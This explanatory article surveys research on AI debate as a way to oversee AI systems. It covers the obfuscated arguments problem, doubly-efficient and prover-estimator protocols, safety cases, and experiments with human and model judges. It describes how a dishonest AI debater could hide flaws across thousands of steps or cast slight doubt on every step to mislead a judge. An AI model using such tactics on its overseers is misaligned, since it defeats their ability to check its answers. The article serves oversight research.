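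Bob's set of questions is usually too large to write down, so Irving uses a copy of Bob saved before the debate, as in cross-examination. This copy, called Cliff, says for each question whether to replace the judge's answer. The protocol tests Cliff on random questions to make sure he doesn't replace answers too often. Cliff might have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid that.

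In a related comment, Irving described debate as a shortcut for an enormous computation that people could in principle carry out. If people's systematic mistakes make that computation unsafe, training the debaters perfectly won't help. Buhl and colleagues likewise list good human input as a separate condition for debate to work.

Wei Dai, commenting on the 2025 post, asked how anyone could measure ε when there are often no correct answers to compare people's answers with. He also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's changes. Suppose a judge knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and Alice wants to prove that one particular program will. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all the answers the judge could give, so Bob can change every one.

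Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate ε by giving larger teams of experts more time. Otherwise, they would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It bases ε on what allows progress on the task, so the judge's real error rate could be higher.

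## False arguments whose error no debater can find

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the honest debater has to find the error. Bob can do this for the list because he has added up every part himself. In their December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

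*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure the function is full of bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either.

A reader of that post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that she shouldn't be able to hide it from a similar model that can see her reasoning. But seeing her reasoning doesn't help Bob find the flaw if Alice doesn't know where it is either.

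### What an obfuscated argument looks like

Barnes and Christiano describe arguments that meet four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is too long for a simple search to be likely to find one of them.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

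In the simplest case, Alice supports a false claim with two subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. If every further split is just as uninformative, then after 13 rounds of splitting there are 8,192 steps, each equally likely to be the false one. Bob has to pick at random, as he did when he couldn't add and had to choose between halves of the list.

The judge can't just reject arguments like this, because a true claim may need one that looks the same. Suppose Bob gives a long, correct argument in which a mistake in any one of thousands of steps could ruin the conclusion. Alice says there is a mistake somewhere but she can't tell where. The judge again sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help him tell the two cases apart, because almost all the steps in Alice's earlier argument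 are correct, as are all of Bob's.

Bob could defend his argument by convincing the judge that Alice should be able to find any flaw in it. Her failure to find one would then count in his favour. But Alice may not be able to find every flaw, or Bob may not know whether she can. He may also know it only from experience. A reader suggested holding a debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion might rest on having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach makes things messy. An expert can't easily break that feeling into steps for a judge.

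A cautious judge could reject every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes pointed out in 2025 that this would protect the judge from false claims. But the judge would also reject true claims that have no simpler support.

### Factoring a large number

The simplest example in the 2020 report uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found the primes, but a computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding any factors. For instance, if an odd number n is prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15 the remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5.

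Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob says it does, because a test shows that it isn't prime. He supports the test with two claims: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it calls a number composite. Alice says there are no such factors, and also makes two claims:

1. There is no prime factor below X.
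2. There is no prime factor above X.

She picks X so that both claims seem equally likely to be false. Bob knows that at least one of them is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. For example, the smaller prime factor of 8,633 (89 × 97) can't exceed the number's square root, about 92.9. Someone who could always tell which half of a range contained that factor would find 89 in at most seven answers. For RSA-2048, about a thousand answers would be enough, but nobody knows a practical way to get them.

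(Taken literally, the example needs a small repair. One prime factor of RSA-2048 is below its square root and the other is above it, so Bob could tell from the size of X that one particular claim was false. Alice has to make both claims about numbers up to the square root, where there is exactly one prime factor.)

Bob can therefore only say that one of Alice's claims must be wrong, and Alice can say the same about his two claims. However far they expand their arguments, they reach a step that one debater calls correct and the other calls probably correct.

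Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find an error in his argument would then be evidence for it, while his failure to find one in hers would be little evidence for hers. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments of her kind. One reader wondered why the judge couldn't check every step of Bob's proof. The researchers were more concerned about cases where the two arguments look alike, and they noted that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

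*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, suggests how Bob might expose Alice's pretence. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether some range contains a factor of the result. Since he knows the answer, he can catch her if she claims to know it and gets it wrong. For this to work, Bob must make up problems that he can solve but that Alice can't tell apart from the real one, which is infeasible for some kinds of puzzle. A reader also objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The researchers acknowledged in reply that they didn't know how to make this protocol work.

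### The physics arguments

The physics examples are less tidy but more worrying, because as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published argument trees for three of these questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a subquestion with the dishonest debater's answer. The answers below a node are supposed to imply the answer at that node.

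Such a tree has a flaw if some node doesn't follow from the ones below it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. At every early branch, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the flaw. The researchers saw no easy way to find it without looking at every node.

The researchers then drew parts of the trees for honest arguments. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. At the bottom, where the judge would decide, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, with one at nearly 100% and the other at 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. Another honest tree had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached something the judge could check. The honest debater would probably have lost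 at one of its nodes and would have had to restructure that part of the argument.

Such small differences matter because they compound over many steps. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps and the judge is 96% sure of each, the chance that all of them are correct is about 29%. If he is 99% sure of each, it is about 74%. A debater can therefore undermine a sound argument by expressing slight doubt about every step, without calling any particular step wrong.

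The researchers looked for features that would distinguish the false arguments from honest ones. One candidate was that a dishonest debater's argument differs from the reasoning behind its belief. But an honest debater may also have relied on instinct and shortcuts, which it has to replace with explicit steps for the judge. Another candidate was that the false arguments are long and depend on every step being correct, but honest arguments can have the same form.

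All this evidence comes from a small group of people working on a few puzzles. The researchers hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws in the arguments. Barnes later thought the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. On the other hand, the researchers suspected that AI systems might be better than people at this kind of deception. Irving and others had already warned that debaters might be unable to compute their best moves, and the human debates showed that a dishonest debater could often cause this problem using ordinary language.

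### Checking steps at random

If neither debater can point to the error, the judge can still check some steps at random. When a fraction f of the steps is wrong, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the judge checks 100 at random. If only one step is wrong, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 9,000 steps to have a 90% chance. But if the conclusion can be false only when at least 5% of the steps are wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps of an argument for a false conclusion will find an error at least 99.4% of the time. That chance would be about the same if the argument had a million steps.

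The table shows how much the judge learns if all 100 checks find no errors, assuming he started at even odds and the argument for a true conclusion would contain no wrong steps.

| Wrong steps out of 10,000 if the conclusion is false | Chance that 100 checks find one | Probability of a true conclusion after 100 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 73% |
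| 500 | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The way Alice supports a claim can therefore matter more than how much support she gives. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim holds if a majority of published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so each random check has about a one in four chance of catching her, and ten checks would catch her about 95% of the time. If she cites exactly 50 papers instead, a single unsupportive one is enough to break her majority, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

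Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge who can't rely on the debaters to find flaws can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws. The argument has to be small, or so robust that only many flaws could make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

The debaters can at least state their doubts as probabilities, but this needs careful scoring. Suppose Bob honestly says that a step has a 98% chance of being right, while Alice says 99.99%. If the judge checks the step and prefers whoever gave the better figure, Alice wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome. Bob then scores 0.02 points less than Alice 98% of the time but about 5.3 points more the other 2%, so honesty gains him 0.09 points on average.

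Bob can also make his estimates depend on one another. If he knows that exactly one of Alice's two subclaims is false, he can give the first a 50% chance of being true, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. This accurately expresses what he knows and rewards accuracy over many debates in training, but it won't help the judge find the false step in this debate.

### Why a long sum escapes the problem

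Random checks would be nearly useless for finding one error in a list of a million numbers. Debate works there because Bob has added up the parts, so he knows the correct figure for any subtotal Alice gets wrong. But with RSA-2048, Bob learns from the test only about the whole number, not about any particular range of possible factors.

The list would cause the same trouble if Bob couldn't add but had a reliable receipt showing that the eight numbers total 64. He would know that Alice's 65 is false, but he couldn't tell from the receipt whether to attack her 33 or her 32. If Alice didn't know where she went wrong either, her argument, though only a sum, would be obfuscated.

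The 2024 post makes a similar distinction for computations in general. Bob can find an error in a fully written-out computation by rerunning it, as in the disputes between servers. Problems arise when the debaters use shortcuts that people can't check. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each needing 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. Writing out everything would take a million steps. If Bob can pick one suspicious step and Alice justifies only that one, they need about 2,000 steps.

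But for some questions the shortcut may give no answer. Alice can then invent answers, and even if only one is wrong, Bob won't know which. He may have to expand all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to a million. In the factoring example, Alice could divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claim that each contains none. At most two of these claims would be false, but Bob would have to search every range to find them.

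### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could use their own concepts to navigate arguments far too large to write out. Theorems about PSPACE and NEXP encouraged this hope, but those theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The researchers concluded that if debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in MA.

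MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, a powerful but untrustworthy wizard, hands King Arthur a written proof. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may toss coins to decide what to check. A question belongs to MA if:

- when the answer is yes, some proof makes Arthur accept with a probability of at least 2/3;
- when the answer is no, every proof makes him accept with a probability of at most 1/3.

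Arthur can reduce his chance of error as much as he likes by repeating the check. MA is therefore NP with a randomized check, and its proofs must have polynomial length. Arthur might, for example, make random checks of a robust argument.

A reader suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments. Each could then read the other's and quote any contradiction or unsupported statement to the judge. The reply was that this would work and was close to how the researchers expected to run debates in practice. But the time needed grows with the length of the argument, and debaters limited to polynomial time can write only polynomial-length arguments, so this method can't handle problems beyond the complexity class MA.

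If developers can check enough steps of an argument to find a rare error, they may not need an elaborate debate. They could have both debaters write out their arguments in full, then have a model trained to imitate a human checker look for flaws. Barnes and Christiano still thought debate might verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

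The limit matters because much of what experts know doesn't come from explicit arguments. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check. An AI that has learned useful concepts from data may be in the same position. Christiano's example is a model that learns to translate without seeing translated texts. It may translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument that would prove the translation is correct to someone who doesn't know the language.

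### Whether the problem will arise in practice

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes gave two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments might be rare, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact argument that doesn't depend on every detail. The second is that, even if they are common, someone might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed. Judges could then trust some large, fragile arguments, such as a proof about a primality test, without also having to trust Alice's claims about factors.

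Her first hope has some support. A reader of the 2024 post observed that an obfuscated argument must spread the possible error over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere. Another commenter thought weaker versions of the problem were common. If the task is to find the best of something, Alice may give the best answer she has found while knowing that more work would probably find a better one. But Bob can usually win such a debate if he gets more computing time than Alice, and developers can check whether the verdict depends on who gets the extra time. Factoring is a harder case because a debater can do an enormous amount of work and make no visible progress until it finds a factor.

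The problem remained open in 2025. Buhl and colleagues called it the primary way debate might fail to reproduce the result of expanding the whole argument, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* listed it as a subject of active research. Prover-estimator debate avoids the problem for arguments that can tolerate small errors, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that the method can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when they lack that tolerance.

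There is little evidence from language models. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since the original report had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters to debate questions about long reading passages. One model broke a claim into parts and chose which part to pursue, and another estimated the probability that each part was true.

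The training mostly failed. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the model making the arguments hardly changed. A sample debate from a larger model contained subclaims that had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and every estimate was close to 50%. Guan and Hou kept the debates short and didn't build a test with deliberately hidden flaws. Their models were too weak to make coherent arguments, so the failure is little evidence about whether stronger models would make obfuscated arguments. They recommend getting the training to work before testing it on long arguments with hidden errors.

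Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, has proposed a test of whether honest debaters can find robust arguments. Two debaters argue about whether a textbook used a particular theorem to prove another. They see the textbook's proof, but the judge doesn't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so pointing out mathematical errors isn't enough. The honest debater has to explain why one proof is the more natural choice, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

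Barnes wanted new experiments to keep the high standards of the 2019 debates, with capable judges and very reliable verdicts. If researchers ask only whether debate beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin, they need many debates, so each must be cheap and shallow. An error that neither debater can find is unlikely to come up in a shallow debate.

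## Protocols designed for debaters with limited computing power

If the rules require a debater to write down every step, she can't hide an error in steps she left out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) develops the theory of such debates. In a doubly efficient debate, the honest debater can win with little more work than the task itself takes, and the judge does far less work than that. The honest debater should win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

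These protocols were designed for tasks such as drafting a long legal contract. Companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas, so every passage has to be right. But having lawyers read an entire contract for each training example would cost far too much.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the task as a computation with T steps. Most steps are mechanical, but some depend on a question that needs human judgement, such as whether a clause is ambiguous. The theory represents human judgement as an oracle, which answers any such question with yes or no but whose workings nobody can inspect. During training, the debaters predict what people would answer, and only the judge asks them. Human time is therefore measured by the number of questions the judge asks.

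Suppose Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and Bob disagrees.

1. Alice writes out the result of every step, including the answers she expects people to give.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those results and redoes that step, asking a person if necessary. Alice wins if her result for the step was right, and otherwise Bob wins.

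If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the ones before it. Bob can find that step by running the computation himself. In the earlier dispute between two servers over running totals, he would name the seventh total right away instead of repeatedly halving the list to find it.

For a computation of T steps, each debater needs on the order of T log T operations, where the logarithm comes from keeping track of a position in the computation. The judge asks at most one question, regardless of T, and the judge's other work grows only with log T and the length of a question.

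This version counts as cross-examination because the judge doesn't read the whole transcript. In a version without cross-examination, Alice states what is in memory halfway through the computation, Bob picks one half, and they repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left, much as in refereed delegation. The judge has to read about log T full descriptions of the memory, which is practical only for computations that need little memory.

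After training, Bob still checks Alice's work whenever someone uses the system, but no person takes part in the check. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### When people give different answers

Two careful people may disagree about whether a contract clause is ambiguous. The 2023 paper therefore also covers an oracle that answers at random, with fixed odds for each question. The paper's example is a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The review must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and whether a flaw is clear is a matter of opinion.

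Alice now states a probability at each step. She might say that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob thinks this is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people whether they see one. Alice wins if the proportion who do is close enough to 75%.

If Bob accepts the figure, the debaters need a random answer that is "yes" 75% of the time, and neither should be able to rig it. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The answer is "yes" if the result is below 0.75, as it is here. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is random.

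Alice could still misstate every probability by an amount too small for Bob to prove, just as she could exploit tolerances in the sum of a list. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most K × δ.

For example, suppose a contract is acceptable only if people approve all of its 1,000 clauses. If each clause's chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that the contract is acceptable falls from 100% to about 37%, so K is at least 632. If the contract needed approval for only a majority of its clauses, and each clause had a 90% chance of approval, K would be between 2 and 3.

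Under this condition, the honest debater needs on the order of K²T log T operations, and the judge asks on the order of K² questions. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result would raise this to about 98%.

The number of questions doesn't depend on T, but it is large. With the constants in the published proof and K = 1, the judge would have to ask people a single disputed question nearly 20 million times, because the proof requires probabilities accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. A tighter proof might require far fewer. The proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, already uses different constants.

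### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to always reach the right verdict. This number grows only logarithmically with the input's length for the problems in PSPACE/poly and for no others. PSPACE/poly includes every problem in PSPACE and also allows the judge a limited amount of prepared advice for each input length.

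The proof starts with any debate that a judge could decide in polynomial time after reading all of it, and applies the protocol to the judge's own computation. Alice now writes out that computation as well, and Bob names a step in it that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads the location Bob gives, Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on, a total of log₂ m + 3 bits if the computation has m elementary steps.

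The judge can't do much better. If it reads ℓ bits, choosing each after seeing the last, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could ever read. When the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so an input of a million bits requires reading about 20. Letting the judge choose bits at random saves at most three, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

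These figures count the bits a judge reads, most of which only give the location to check. In the earlier example of a circuit with a million gates, 20 of the 23 bits do this. The figures don't measure how long a person would need to understand what is at that location. The paper also leaves open how much a judge has to read when the debaters have limited computing power, although the 2023 protocol already keeps the reading short for computations that Alice can write out in full.

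### Where obfuscation returns

Some arguments are too long to write out. A language model, for instance, may have learned a quick rule of thumb whose full justification would be as long as its training data. The 2024 post on debate and oracles addresses the objection that an AI's reasoning may not break down into steps a person could check. It argues that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so on a standard assumption in computer science, one can imitate the other with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. But a polynomial increase can still be impractically large. If the number of steps grows as n¹⁰⁰, an input of length 10 needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

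The post therefore adds a second oracle to represent what the debaters can tell without working it out. This oracle can answer everything people can and more, though it may also answer "I don't know". As in the earlier example of 1,000 steps, Alice expands only the answer that Bob picks, which saves more steps with each added level. If there are k levels of t steps each, the debate takes about k × t steps, while the fully expanded argument would take tᵏ. With five levels of 100 steps each, the debate takes about 500 steps, while the full argument would take ten billion.

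The saving depends on Bob picking the right answer to expand. He can do this in the 2023 protocol because people have an answer to every question and he can predict it. Here, Alice can invent answers where her oracle has none, so the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol in which Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong, so Bob no longer has to find the false step.

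The debate begins with Alice answering the question yes or no and Bob giving the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
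3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination using those probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true.
5. Alice gains or loses points depending on the result, and picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's answer takes the place of the random draw. If p is Bob's probability for the current claim, Alice's payoff is

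stake × s × (outcome − p).

The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The random draw in the earlier rounds tests whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. If he gives a claim a 20% chance but gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 60%, Alice can gain by having said that 20% was too low.

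Now suppose Alice argues for a false claim with four subclaims, all of which need to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a 0% chance and each subclaim a 75% chance, adding that exactly one subclaim is false. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the random draw. She picks a subclaim for the judge to check. If she says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time in four, for an average of zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high. Alice therefore gains nothing from her obfuscated argument, even though Bob never located the error.

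If Alice had planted the error herself, she could pick that subclaim, say that 75% was too high, and gain 0.75. Bob therefore has to know about as much as she does. The central theorem is that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth.

The proof starts with a Bob who treats every combination of subclaims as equally likely. Whenever Alice can beat his estimates, the procedure adjusts them to remove her advantage, and it needs relatively few adjustments. However, each adjustment uses the true answers, which could take exponential time to find, so nobody can run this procedure in practice. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

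The proof also allows for a very large Bob if Alice uses many subclaims at once, because he has to give a probability for every combination. With q subclaims, his size grows as q × 8^q, which is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can also deny a true claim by spreading his doubt across its subclaims. Suppose Alice defends a true claim with 100 true subclaims, and the claim fails if any of them is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent with giving the main claim a 0% chance, yet he is off by only one percentage point on whichever subclaim Alice picks, so he is penalized very little for denying the claim.

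The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold even if the errors are correlated in the most damaging way.

For example, if a claim is true when most of nine studies support it, and six do, then two of those six would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If a random pair of the six is always wrong, each of the six is wrong with probability one third, and the claim is overturned every time, so ρ is 3. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

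| Support for the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All nine studies, where a majority is enough | 5 | 1.8 |
| Six of the nine, where a majority is enough | 2 | 3 |
| Five of the nine, where a majority is enough | 1 | 5 |
| All nine, where every one is needed | 1 | 9 |

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose ρ is 3 and Bob assigns a true claim a probability of 70% when it should be 100%. To keep his probabilities consistent, he has to be off by at least 10 percentage points on some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim, and because the stakes have tripled, a 10-point error carries the same penalty as the original 30-point error. Bob therefore can't reduce his penalty by spreading his error across subclaims.

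The first version of the proof mistakenly defined stability by how likely each subclaim was given the others, rather than by each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as authors.

### What the theorem guarantees

In a debate that can go d levels deep, if Alice answers correctly with a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims, she expects at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points whatever Bob does. With ρ = 3 and three levels, that minimum is 1/81 of a point. If her answers are always wrong, Bob can keep her average score close to zero with a suitable strategy, even when her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

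In the main result, Alice commits to a strategy and the other player then chooses the best response, which makes the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. Alice gives the right answer to more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, provided that all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of them have a stable argument that she can answer. With ρ = 3 and three levels, the theorem guarantees that she is right more than 95% of the time only if at most one question in 8,100 lacks a stable argument and at most the same proportion have subclaims she can't answer. The guarantee is also only an average, so a judge can't use it to determine whether the answer to a particular question is right.

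Long chains in which every step matters get almost no benefit. In the debate about the list, each sum depends on two smaller sums, so ρ is 2. For a million numbers and 20 levels, Alice's reward for honesty would be about one two-millionth of a point. An ordinary debate works better there because Bob can compute the sums. The same problem arises with mathematical proofs, and the paper suggests having debaters write them in Lean so that a computer can check them. The theorem also doesn't help if Alice is right about the conclusion but can't answer the subclaims.

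The paper defends the restriction by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. In its example of code review, Alice has to supply enough tests to show that her program probably works even if Bob doubts each one. The restriction seems reasonable for evidence from experiments or tests, but it doesn't suit the legal contract that motivated the 2023 paper, where one comma could be worth millions. Alice would have to find a different argument about the contract, with enough overlapping evidence to still hold if a few pieces are wrong.

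### Choosing what to check at random

Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the corrected proof, have since replaced the probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, meaning ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

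If Alice falsely says that six of nine studies support her, Bob has at least a one in three chance of picking one that doesn't. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ per level, or 1/ρᵈ over a debate with d levels. With ρ = 3 and three levels, he catches a false claim in at least one of every 27 debates on average. Over 80 debates, each ending in one human judgement, he would have a 95% chance of catching it. Expanding the whole argument would take 9³ = 729 judgements.

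Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so he doesn't have to match Alice's knowledge. The guarantee holds for each question separately. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and an honest Bob has this chance of catching a lie, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than under the earlier protocol, in which Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

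They also prove that nobody can do much better within this framework. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, being right at least 95% of the time takes at least 0.9 × ρᵈ human answers. For ρ = 3 and d = 3 levels, that is 25. This count includes the answers Bob looks up or works out himself, so it doesn't conflict with the 20 additions a judge needs for a million numbers, because Bob has already done nearly a million additions before that debate starts.

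The result comes close to proving Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that a judge who can't rely on the debaters to find flaws can trust only arguments whose flaws random checks would find. The result depends on treating human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues think a better protocol would have to drop that assumption or use what Bob can work out for himself. They doubt that the best-known methods for avoiding the assumption would work here, because somebody would essentially have to read the code that implements human judgement.

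If random checks are enough, the second debater may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, replace the two debaters with one untrusted adviser who must answer the judge's questions about a computation. They object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Their method works if changing a small fraction ε of the human answers doesn't change the result. The number of answers the judge has to check then grows with 1/ε, not with the total number of answers.

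For computations without this tolerance, Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method with a single adviser can work in general, because the judge would have to check every human answer. Doubly-efficient debate can handle these computations as long as Alice can write them out and Bob can check them. The debaters don't need equal ability, since an honest debater who can do the task beats any opponent, but one of the two must be honest.

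### What no theorem supplies

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system trained by debate. They wanted to see what a developer would have to show besides a theorem about the protocol. They concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Three of the gaps concern training, human answers and the system's behavior after training.

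Training has to bring the debaters close to the equilibrium in the theorem. In prover-estimator debate, Bob should already have adapted to Alice's current strategy whenever she learns from a debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The reward for honesty may also be too weak to learn from. Developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, which is 27 for ρ = 3 and three levels but about a million for ρ = 4 and ten levels.

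All these protocols treat the judge's last answer as the truth, so the human answers have to be good enough. The 2023 theorem allows for random variation in human answers but not for consistent mistakes. It also assumes that debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether this is too much to expect of AI systems. If Bob mispredicts what people will say about a clause in the contract, he may attack a sound step or let a bad one through.

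The system also has to behave well outside training. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over the training questions, so a system that was right about 95% of those might be wrong far more often about unfamiliar ones. It might also make its few mistakes where they do the most harm. Developers would have to keep checking for both problems while the system was in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because they mostly justify a finished system, although some call for monitoring after deployment. In other safety-critical industries, by contrast, engineers use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

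## Experiments on whether debate leads judges to the truth

Since 2018, researchers have tested debate mostly by checking whether judges pick the right answer more often with debate than without it. They need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. Some hide a text or picture from the judge, so a debater can settle a dispute by showing the right piece of it. Hiding a text mainly tests whether debaters bring up the right evidence. Other researchers let the judge see everything but choose one who reasons less well or knows less about the subject. A judge who sees everything but can't work out the answer is closer to the one in the earlier example, who has the whole list but can add only two numbers at a time.

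Researchers compare debate with letting the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which the judge listens to one adviser who argues for a single answer. Experimenters often assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that judges do worse with such an adviser than with debate, and that many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the evidence. Consultancy is harder for debate to beat when the adviser may choose which answer to defend, since a capable adviser will often choose the right one.

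### Debates about something the judge can't see

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment, reported in their 2018 paper, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole picture, argued for different digits and took turns revealing one pixel. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, so the game tested only the choice of evidence, as in Kovařík and Carey's model.

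Debates in words were less successful at first. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues published two studies in which human judges answered hard questions about long stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The judges read one or two rounds of short arguments for competing answers. The arguments didn't make them significantly more accurate.

Michael and colleagues got a better result with the same dataset in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Debaters who had read a story argued before judges who could see only the passages the debaters quoted. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that debate was no longer effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Michael and colleagues also warned that on some questions both sides' best arguments might be too complex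 for the judge, leading to a stalemate.

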